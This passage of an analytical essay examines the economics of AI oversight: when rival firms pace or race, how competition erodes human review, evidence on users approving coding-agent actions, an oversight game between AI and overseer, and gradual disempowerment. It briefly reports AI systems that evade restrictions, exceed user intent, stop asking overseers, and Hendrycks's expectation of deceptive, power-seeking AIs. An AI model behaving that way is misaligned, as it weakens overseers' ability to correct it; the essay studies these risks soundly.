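Once both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage, safety improvements reduce the overall risk. Bitter enemies reach this point at higher levels of risk, so a safety improvement is more likely to help them than milder rivals, who would have held back without it. Stafford and his co-authors apply this to fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had refrained from fielding for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A slight improvement in reliability might persuade governments to field them while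 the risk was still large. The researchers suggest it may sometimes be better to hold back a safety result until it reduces the risk substantially, or to work on making a less powerful version safer.

### When firms pace and when they race

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to pace the frontier, which means advancing AI capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-maximising firms would do this without a government forcing them to. One-shot race models can't be used to answer that question because the competitors in them never react to each other.

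In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the yearly rate of disaster, given that none has happened yet. It can grow with the distance above the threshold, but in the simplest case it is constant.

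A firm's profit is proportional to exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Its own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose both firms start exactly on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) and there is no risk. The present value of each firm, as a multiple of its current annual profit, is

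1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If they race, their profits grow at rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future in the same way as a higher discount rate would:

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good as racing when the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the risk the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the growth they give up. The discount rate *r* cancels out, although it has to exceed α − β for the values to be finite.

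A different cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. Suppose this firm is ahead and on the threshold, and slows from speed 1 to speed *g* for a short time, *dt*. It avoids a risk of λ*dt*, but its capability is lower by (1 − *g*)*dt* from then on, which costs it a fraction α(1 − *g*)*dt* of its profits. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α. This cutoff is higher than the one for joint pacing because a firm that slows down alone still suffers from its rival's progress.

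Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs divide the possible outcomes into three regions. Their result covers equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. If the hazard varies, λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

| Hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing; firms that start level on the threshold never pace for good |
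| (1 − *g*)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
| λ > (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The middle region resembles the assurance game. Both firms prefer pacing (at the lower boundary they are indifferent), but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival always races would get 0.3448 times its initial annual profit by racing immediately, and 0.3396 times by slowing down until the rival caught up and then racing. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

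### What a lower hazard could do

Corrigibility would presumably lower the hazard, because developers could correct dangerous behaviour before it led to a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh do not apply their model to corrigibility, so the conclusions below are inferences from the model.

This example uses invented annual rates of α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25. A year of racing raises a firm's profit by about 65% if its rival stands still, and a year of racing by the rival lowers it by about 26%. The lower cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the upper one is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If λ is 0.15 without corrigibility, it is in the middle region. Pacing is then worth 6.7 times a firm's current annual profit and racing is worth 5 times, so the firms do better if they can agree to pace, though they may be racing anyway.

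Now suppose that corrigibility cuts λ to 0.05, with the rest of the hazard coming from misuse and from errors that people don't catch in time. Racing is now worth 10 and pacing is still worth 6.7. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years of racing is 1 − exp(−10λ), which gives the following results:

| What the firms do | Ten-year risk before | Ten-year risk after |
|---|---|---|
| They were pacing and now race | 0% | 39% |
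| They were racing and still race | 78% | 39% |

If an observer doesn't know whether the firms would have paced without corrigibility, corrigibility raises the expected ten-year risk when the chance that they would have is above about 49%, and lowers it when the chance is smaller.

The size of the improvement matters too. If λ falls only to 0.12, pacing is still an equilibrium. If it falls to just below 0.10, pacing is no longer stable, and firms that switch to racing face a ten-year risk of about 63%. If it falls to 0.01, they still race, but the risk is about 10%. The worst improvement for firms that were pacing is therefore one just large enough to make racing worthwhile, as in the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe.

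At a hazard of 0.05, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have no collective action problem for an agreement to solve. The trouble is that they count only their own lost profits, while a disaster may also hurt everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of those wider losses.

The example meets the conditions for the three regions, but not those for all of Fudenberg and Koh's stronger results. They prove that when strategies can depend on everything the firms have done so far, low risk leads to perpetual racing if *r* + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, that threshold is 1.7, and *r* + λ is only 0.30. Firms with a hazard of 0.05 might therefore find some arrangement other than constant racing, although permanent pacing is impossible because either firm can guarantee itself more by racing.

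The table's starting risk of zero also depends on the firms actually pacing, and even firms that cooperate well might choose something riskier. When λ is 0.15, *r* + λ is 0.40, which is less than α. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case the firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing.

### Hidden capabilities

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see what its rival is doing, but in practice AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployment reveals the capability to the rival, and only deployed capabilities produce profit or risk. A firm can now agree to pace, race in secret, and gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. With a lag of one year and *g* at 0.5, the lead equals half a year of racing.

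Pacing fails at any lag when λ is below the lower cutoff and can last at any lag when λ is at or above the upper one. Hidden capabilities therefore affect pacing only between the cutoffs, where pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, although Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium here.

In the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of up to about 2.4 years when λ is 0.15, but only about 11 months when λ is 0.12. If the firms conceal their progress for a year or more, a modest improvement in safety can therefore end pacing even though λ stays above the lower cutoff. This happens because the improvement leaves a firm that cheats with less to fear from the race that follows. If both firms let an outside evaluator track their internal models, they could shorten the lag and make pacing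 easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier AI.

### When corrigibility speeds up safety work

Corrigibility could also raise *g*. If an AI lets people inspect, correct and retrain it, they can learn from its mistakes, and they might understand in months a safety problem that would otherwise have taken years. The firms then give up less growth by pacing, so pacing becomes easier.

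At the lower hazard of 0.05, pacing becomes an equilibrium again if *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and racing stops being one if *g* exceeds 0.9. In general, the ratio λ/(1 − *g*) determines which equilibria exist. Pacing is an equilibrium when the ratio is at least α − β, and racing is one when it is at most α. Corrigibility therefore makes pacing easier if it shrinks 1 − *g*, the gap between the speeds of racing and safety work, by a larger proportion than it shrinks the hazard. In the example, the hazard falls by two-thirds, so *g* would have to rise above 0.83 for pacing to be easier than it was at the start.

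This condition is hard to meet, and faster safety work may not be enough. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance above it, the cutoffs do not fall to zero as *g* approaches 1. When the hazard grows slowly enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

A single large advance in safety is more benign than a permanently lower hazard. If corrigibility raises the safety threshold by one unit and changes nothing else, firms that were pacing can race for 1/(1 − *g*) years (two years in the example) without any risk of disaster, then go back to pacing. An observer would see the race speed up and might wrongly conclude that it had become more dangerous.

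But corrigible AI may also speed up capability research. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem, because more useful AI and the insights gained from aligning it can advance capabilities more than safeguards. Even equal acceleration makes pacing harder in the model. If capabilities and safety both advance 20% faster, *g* is still half the top speed, but firms give up 20% more growth each year by pacing, and the lower cutoff rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

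### What an assessor would have to measure

An assessor would first need to know whether developers are holding back now, and why. If they are already racing as fast as they can, corrigibility can't make them much less cautious and probably reduces the risk. If they are delaying a release because they fear they could not correct the AI, corrigibility would remove their reason to delay. Internal records of delayed or cancelled releases would help, if they show whether the reason was safety, a shortage of computing power or a lack of customers.

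The hazard is much harder to measure, and the assessor needs two estimates of it. One is the hazard developers believe in, which determines how fast they go, and the other is the actual hazard, which determines the damage. Suppose the two firms think corrigibility has cut λ to 0.05 when it has only fallen to 0.12. They race, expecting a ten-year risk of 39%, but the actual risk is about 70%. Guest and colleagues recommend independent audits partly because work on alignment can create a false sense of security. Critch and Krueger give the example of assuming that people can always turn an AI off, an assumption that holds for simple machines but not for a system that food distribution depends on.

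To estimate *g*, an assessor could compare how long people take to find, understand and fix a safety problem with how long developers take to produce a more capable model. Even if an AI is corrigible and developers fix each fault quickly, the safety threshold hardly moves unless they also learn how to prevent the next one. Sales data could give a rough idea of α and β by showing how a developer's revenue responds to its own new models and to its rivals'. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* similarly splits the incentive to race into parts that come from discounting, from harm to others and from the contest itself.

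The most direct evidence would be what developers do after a safeguard improves. If they give the AI more permissions, shorten testing or remove human approvals, they are offsetting at least some of the safety gain. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes what looks like such a case. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and used it more autonomously than any earlier one. The company judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for previous models.

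Better alignment may not be why Mythos Preview was given more autonomy. The model was also much more capable than its predecessors, which would itself be a reason to give it more work, and which made it better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic had also improved its monitoring, and it released the model only to a small group of customers. To separate the effect of alignment from that of capability, an assessor would need to compare models that are similarly capable but differ in how easily people can correct them, and see whether developers give the more correctable ones more freedom.

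## How to find the point where human review is dropped

An insurer that lets its AI settle claims alone saves its reviewers' wages and pays its customers sooner, but it also makes errors that a reviewer would have caught. Whether it keeps human review depends on the cost of staff and delay, how many errors reviewers catch, and who pays for uncaught errors. Rough estimates of these are enough to work out when the insurer will stop reviewing claims and whether competition is the reason.

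### What review costs and what it saves

Suppose the insurer's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and each review costs $6, for a total of $6,000 a day. Two of the decisions are wrong, and each error costs the firm $4,000. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors, or 1.6 a day on average, which saves the firm $6,400. Review leaves the firm $400 a day better off, so the firm keeps it.

Faster rivals then take $1,000 a day in business from the firm because its customers have to wait. Review now leaves the firm $600 a day worse off, so it stops reviewing. But an error also hurts people outside the firm, such as the tenants of a building whose owner cannot pay for repairs. If this harm comes to $5,000 per error, review prevents 1.6 × $9,000 = $14,400 of harm a day at a cost of $6,000, so it is worth keeping for society as a whole. Society loses nothing if the business only moves to another insurer. If customers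 leave because waiting hurts them, some of the $1,000 is a cost to society, but review would be worth keeping even if all of it were.

Society gains $8,400 a day from review, and the firm loses $600. Harm to outsiders accounts for $8,000 of the $9,000 difference, and rivalry for only $1,000. But the firm is so close to breaking even on review that removing the rivalry would be enough to bring review back. Making the firm pay $375 towards the harm to outsiders for each error that gets through would also be enough, because 1.6 × $375 = $600.

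To tell which of the two is responsible, one can ask whether the firm would keep review if it had no rivals. Review pays for a firm when

*qdL* > *c* + *r*,

where *q* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, *L* is the firm's loss from an error, *c* is the cost of a review, and *r* is the custom the firm loses per decision by being slow. For a firm without rivals, *r* is zero. Society also leaves out *r*, and adds the harm to outsiders to *L*. The example gives the following pattern:

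| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Firm with rivals | Firm without rivals | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.19 | Keeps review | Keeps review | Keeps review |
| 1.88 to 2.19 | Drops it | Keeps review | Keeps review |
| 0.83 to 1.88 | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps review |
| Below 0.83 | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |

As its AI improves, the firm moves down the table. With these numbers, rivalry makes it stop human review slightly early, and harm to outsiders makes it stop much too early. If delay cost the firm $5,000 a day in lost business, rivalry would matter more, and the firm would stop review at 3.4 errors per 1,000. In the bottom row, nobody gains from having a person check every decision, so dropping review is not always a failure.

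Rivalry is harder to separate from harm to outsiders when the outsiders are the firm's own competitors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Replacing a worker saves the firm *s*, but the worker then has less to spend, so the industry loses ℓ in sales. With *N* firms, the one that automates loses only ℓ/*N*. If each further task is harder to automate, at a rate *k*, each firm automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the firms would jointly prefer (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

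In their illustration, *s* is 70% of a wage and ℓ is 35%. Two firms then automate 1.5 times as much as would be best for them jointly, and ten firms automate 1.9 times as much. Reviewers are workers too, so the same pressure applies to their jobs. A monopoly would not automate more than is best for it, but it would still ignore the tenants in the insurance example.

### Why markets may select for delegation

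*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives an explicitly speculative account of how a whole economy could lose its human reviewers. In this account, people check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, firms remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back lose out to less cautious competitors.

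Competition could remove human review through selection, which requires variation, differences in success, and a way of keeping or copying what works. Firms vary in how much they review, those with fewer reviewers have lower costs, and firms copy successful competitors. Human review could therefore disappear without anyone wanting it to, which would be one form of gradual disempowerment.

Most of Hendrycks's paper is about selection among the AIs themselves, which he expects to favour deceptive and power-seeking ones. A corrigible AI would not deceive its overseer, but the overseer still chooses its constraints. In Hendrycks's story, less responsible companies replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and a corrigible AI would accept that change as it would any other.

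Developers add to the pressure because they earn more from an AI that can work alone. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the main prize in the race to AGI is the money companies now spend on human labour. He thinks an AI can replace people wholesale only if it combines autonomy with generality and intelligence. An AI that needs constant supervision is therefore worth much less to its maker. Aguirre expects many of the race's risks to remain even if AI reliably does what people want.

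Selection through growth alone would be slow. If firms without review start with 10% of a market and their sales grow 20% a year faster than everyone else's, they need about 12 years to reach half of it. Managers can copy a rival in weeks, so most of the pressure probably comes from imitation, which managers can also decide against. Selection also depends on how much money a firm has left after paying for its errors. Careless firms are at a disadvantage if they have to pay quickly, but they gain if careful firms close before those payments are due.

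Hendrycks is right to worry about what managers infer from a long run without corrections. Suppose a fault occasionally makes 500 of the insurer's decisions wrong in a single day, which costs the firm $2 million, as much as 333 days of review. If such days come once in 333 days on average and reviewers would prevent the whole loss, review pays for itself by preventing these losses alone. But the firm would still have about a one-in-three chance of going a year without such a day, and its managers could easily conclude that the reviewers had nothing to do.

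### How review fades while the off switch works

Human review tends to end gradually, and somebody can still switch the AI off at every stage. A firm usually starts by having a person approve each action, then moves to checking only exceptions, then to looking at totals, and finally produces reports that nobody reads.

Reviewing only exceptions is often an improvement. Suppose the insurer's AI flags its 100 most doubtful decisions each day, and these include three-quarters of the errors. Reviewing them costs $600 and catches 1.2 errors, which saves $4,800. The firm's net gain rises from $400 to $4,200, and society's rises from $8,400 to $10,200. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat monitoring as something to fit to the task. It can be continuous, periodic or triggered by an event, and irreversible actions need stricter control. They borrow the idea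 of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise well, and ask how many AI agents one person can oversee without tiring or making too many errors.

The drawback is that people now see only the errors the AI suspects. A corrigible AI will flag its doubts honestly, but the remaining quarter of the errors are in decisions it considers sound, which no person checks. The firm may also stop checking exceptions when the AI improves. If errors fall to one-tenth of their old level, checking exceptions saves the firm $480 a day but costs it $600, so the firm stops, although society would still gain $1,080 from the same checks.

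A reviewer who checks totals might look at how many claims the AI refuses each day. If it normally refuses about 100 out of 1,000, chance alone will typically move that number up or down by nine or ten. Two extra wrongful refusals a day would take about three months to stand out from this variation, even if nothing else changed in the meantime. Totals are therefore nearly useless for finding a small, steady number of wrongful refusals, though they work well for spotting a sudden breakdown.

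By the last stage, the system still produces its daily report, but the person who receives it has other work and no longer opens it. The firm can truthfully tell a regulator that it has a monitoring process and an off switch, but nobody at the firm is likely to learn of a reason to use the switch.

### What people do when an AI agent asks permission

AI coding agents provide the best data on the first of these stages, because they ask for permission as they work and record the answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't necessarily mean that users were careless. Users also rejected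 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they were willing to disagree when they had something substantial to read.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, where one of the permission requests contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so combining auto mode with human review would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

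The testers were not protecting their own code and had little to lose, so people at work may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default. Its earlier test had a less favorable result: the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic advised against using the check to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

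Still, the experiment shows that an approval can be worth very little. If the insurer's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, they would save the firm $1,088 a day and society $2,448, too little to justify $6,000 in wages. It would make more sense to improve the review or replace it with something better, as a machine was in this experiment.

Experienced users let an agent run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's request and the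 agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, which is plausible. But users can interrupt only if they are watching, and the longest turns nearly doubled to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The same study looked at 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Just 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions without access to any review that happened elsewhere in a customer's system.

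*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and objected to or corrected the agent's work after 45.7% of them, according to labels that an AI model assigned. These early adopters did check the agent's work, but mostly after it had acted, which is too late to prevent a mistake such as deleting the wrong database.

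Checking afterwards may also miss a lot. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. The difference could partly reflect the kinds of project people hand over completely, so it does not isolate the effect of review.

Developers' own reports are broadly consistent with the logs. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most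 or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so awareness of the danger is evidently not enough to ensure careful review.

Neither survey used a representative sample, and people may overstate their own care. But careless approval seems to have consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some users do to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

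Changes in the work also make approval harder. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. In terms of the insurance example, each faster agent raises *r*, the loss from making it wait for a person.

### Whether overseers keep the skill to oversee

Firms also drop review sooner if reviewers become less skilled. In the insurance example, a firm without rivals keeps review only if reviewers catch at least 75% of errors, and a firm with rivals keeps it only if they catch at least 87.5%. For society, review is worth keeping as long as they catch at least about 33%. If practice with AI makes reviewers worse, firms could therefore drop review long before it stopped being useful to everyone else.

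Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are losing oversight of AI agents. They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is least prepared when the machine fails. People overseeing an AI agent also have to follow a long plan, judge each step as an expert and keep track of several sources at once, while doing their own work.

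*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell and colleagues, brings together studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings are consistent with the decline in doctors' tumour detection that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. But Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from self-reports, older kinds of automation and tasks such as essay writing. The evidence that people lose skills they stop using is stronger than the evidence that overseeing an agent causes the loss.

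One danger they describe could arise even with a corrigible AI. If developers train an AI on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will produce more summaries of that kind, which will make users even less attentive. This can happen without the AI or its developers intending it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for someone to judge, while someone using an agent has to authorise a series of actions as they unfold. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that tools alone can cure fatigue. The remedies they suggest include breaks, regular practice without AI, separating reviewers from people who benefit when the AI's work is approved, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

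Planted errors would also help with the problem of paying reviewers to work carefully. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a finding by Bastani and Cachon that, as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive. For example, a reviewer who checks 200 of the insurer's decisions a day can expect to catch about 0.32 errors. If careful work takes extra effort worth $50 a day, the bonus for each catch would have to be about $156 to make that effort worthwhile. If the AI became ten times more reliable, the bonus would have to be about $1,560. Planting five errors a day would reduce the necessary bonus to about $12 per catch.

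### When an AI should ask and a person should look

If people can't check everything well, they should focus where checking is most useful. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an AI and its human overseer. At each step, the AI either acts alone ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The person can change the action or shut the AI down only if the AI asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the AI's proposed action goes ahead. The model therefore relies on corrigibility, since an AI that never asks can't be corrected.

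An invented example shows how oversight can disappear from this game. Suppose that a decision has a 1% chance of causing a $4,000 loss, asking costs $1, overseeing costs $5, and a person who oversees after the AI asks will catch 80% of errors. The expected costs, which both sides want to minimise, are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | $40 | $45 |
| AI asks | $41 | $14 |

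The AI and the person both do best when the AI asks and the person oversees. But if the person always trusts the AI, asking only adds a $1 cost, and if the AI never asks, overseeing only adds a $5 cost. The top-left cell, where the AI doesn't ask and the person trusts it, is therefore also an equilibrium. An AI that learns from experience with an inattentive overseer could learn not to ask, even though both share the same goal.

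Overman and Bayati look for conditions in which more autonomy is safe. They assume that the game has a shared potential, Φ, a quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected value whenever that player alone changes its policy. This allows them to write

value to the AI = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's policy,

value to the person = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's policy.

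If the AI gains by asking less, Φ must have risen, which also benefits the person. The person's other term could still fall and cancel that benefit, so Overman and Bayati rule this out by assuming that asking is a burden. They prove that the AI then cannot gain from extra autonomy at the person's expense. They also prove that, if both players share a reward that penalizes safety violations and interaction, some safe pair of policies uses the least oversight possible. With that pair, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy in a way that stays safe.

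In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the AI learned to ask and the simulated person learned to oversee near the lava, and they left each other alone elsewhere, with no safety violations. The simulated person knew nothing about the task and picked a random action that avoided the lava. Overman and Bayati also tested the method on realistic tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and safety violations fell. But a language model played the overseer, so the test is weak evidence of how real people behave when they get bored.

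The guarantees also cover only the person in the game. If the insurer trains its AI to ask whenever the expected saving exceeds the $6 cost of asking and overseeing, the AI will ask when the chance of error is above 0.19%. Counting the harm to outsiders would lower that threshold to 0.08%. When the chance of error is between 0.08% and 0.19%, a perfectly corrigible AI acts alone because its overseer trained it to ignore harm to outsiders. Overman and Bayati do not include competitors, but a rival that made delay more expensive would raise the AI's threshold further.

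### The flash crash and the return of a pause

Stock markets went through something similar long before AI agents. By 2010, programs were placing orders far faster than anyone could approve them. The programs did not resist correction, and their owners could switch them off at any time.

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report that September by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.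 In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

The fund's program finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, with people entering some of the orders and the programs taking account of price and time. The program followed its owner's instructions, and the owner could have stopped it, but the process no longer included the review that might have prompted someone to do so.

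The exchange's system stopped the fall by pausing all trading in the contract for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover. Individual firms had also paused their programs, but this protected only those firms and left the market with fewer buyers. Some shares had hardly any buyers left, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. A seller that paused alone also risked getting a worse price than its competitors. The exchange's pause avoided this risk because it applied to every firm.

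Regulators then added five-minute halts for individual shares whose price moved sharply, and later lowered the threshold for stopping the whole market. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped US share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. But a badly designed halt can make a sell-off worse. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days, when traders appeared to be rushing to sell before the next halt.

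Trading halts work partly because an exchange can monitor every price and stop every participant at once. The two insurers don't operate through an exchange. A regulator could still require both to hold certain decisions until a person has checked them. This would remove the $1,000 advantage of being faster, but someone would have to verify that the person was really checking.

### When firms keep review anyway

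Many firms have good reasons to keep human review even when no rule requires it. If errors cost the insurer $5,000 instead of $4,000, review would save it $8,000 a day and would still be worth keeping after the loss of $1,000 in business. People seem to be more careful when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrative access. Tomašev and colleagues point out that monitoring an AI on high-consequence tasks can be so expensive that giving the work to a person costs less.

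This protection is strongest where an error shows up soon, someone can trace it to the firm, and the firm bears most of the loss. A software company whose agent takes down its own website meets all three conditions. An insurer that wrongly refuses a small claim may meet none, because the customer may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

Liability can fill part of that gap, but the share of losses that outsiders recover has to rise as AI improves. With two errors a day, the insurer facing fast rivals keeps review if outsiders can expect to recover at least 7.5% of their losses from it. With one error a day, it keeps review only if they can expect to recover at least 95%, although review would still be worthwhile for society. Courts are unlikely to award nearly that much when many victims each lose a little or don't know whom to sue. Liability also does little to deter a firm that would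 go bankrupt before it paid.

Customers can have the same effect if enough of them prefer a careful firm. In the example, review would survive if it attracted a little more than $600 a day in extra business. Some demand for oversight clearly exists. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions they could limit, observe or reverse. But developers can watch their agents work, while an insurer's customers cannot tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. A firm could test its reviewers with planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and let an outside auditor publish the share they caught so that customers could compare firms.

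## How to judge whether delegated control can be taken back

An insurer that has stopped reviewing claims can start again if it can find and afford reviewers. But in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if a whole society slowly loses influence over the economy, the state and culture, the loss could be effectively irreversible, even if no AI seizes power. That makes gradual disempowerment a hard test for a plan that relies on corrigible AI.

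### The argument, claim by claim

People have some direct control over institutions because they vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues claim that institutions also serve people because institutions need people's work. David Duvenaud, Kulveit's co-author, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that Western states have treated their citizens well for 200 or 300 years because freedom and private property were the most effective way to produce growth.

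Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with its conclusion but thinks it is too kind to present institutions. He thinks they often serve people badly and can keep doing so because modern economies produce such a large surplus. Pensioners are a difficult case for the paper's conclusion, since democratic governments look after them fairly well even though they do little paid work. But pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to retire one day, so it is hard to know what their votes would achieve if nobody's work were needed.

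The paper next claims that AI removes the need for people. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and strikes do it little harm. Duvenaud accepts the economists' point that there is always more useful work to do, but he thinks people will eventually be too slow and unreliable to be worth employing, much as firms would not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

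Competition then puts anyone who keeps human workers at a disadvantage. A hospital might prefer human surgeons, but if AI surgeons made fewer mistakes, the hospital would look irresponsible for using humans. Hendrycks describes this selection among firms, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it in governments and cultural life too.

Losses in one area also make losses elsewhere harder to prevent. Citizens could use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The resulting policies make those companies richer still. In culture, ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and died out. AI can produce and spread ideas without being harmed by them, which weakens this safeguard.

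Mutual reinforcement can also work in people's favour, because well-paid, well-informed voters can protect the arrangements that keep them that way. Reinforcement would therefore speed up a decline that had already begun, but any reason to expect a decline must come from the earlier claims about need and competition.

### Where the argument needs misaligned AI

The argument so far holds even if the AI is perfectly obedient. Obedience even strengthens it, because an obedient AI is a better substitute for an employee. Duvenaud's simplest example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know it is poor, but a producer who makes something better loses views. The market would still reward clickbait if every producer had an obedient AI.

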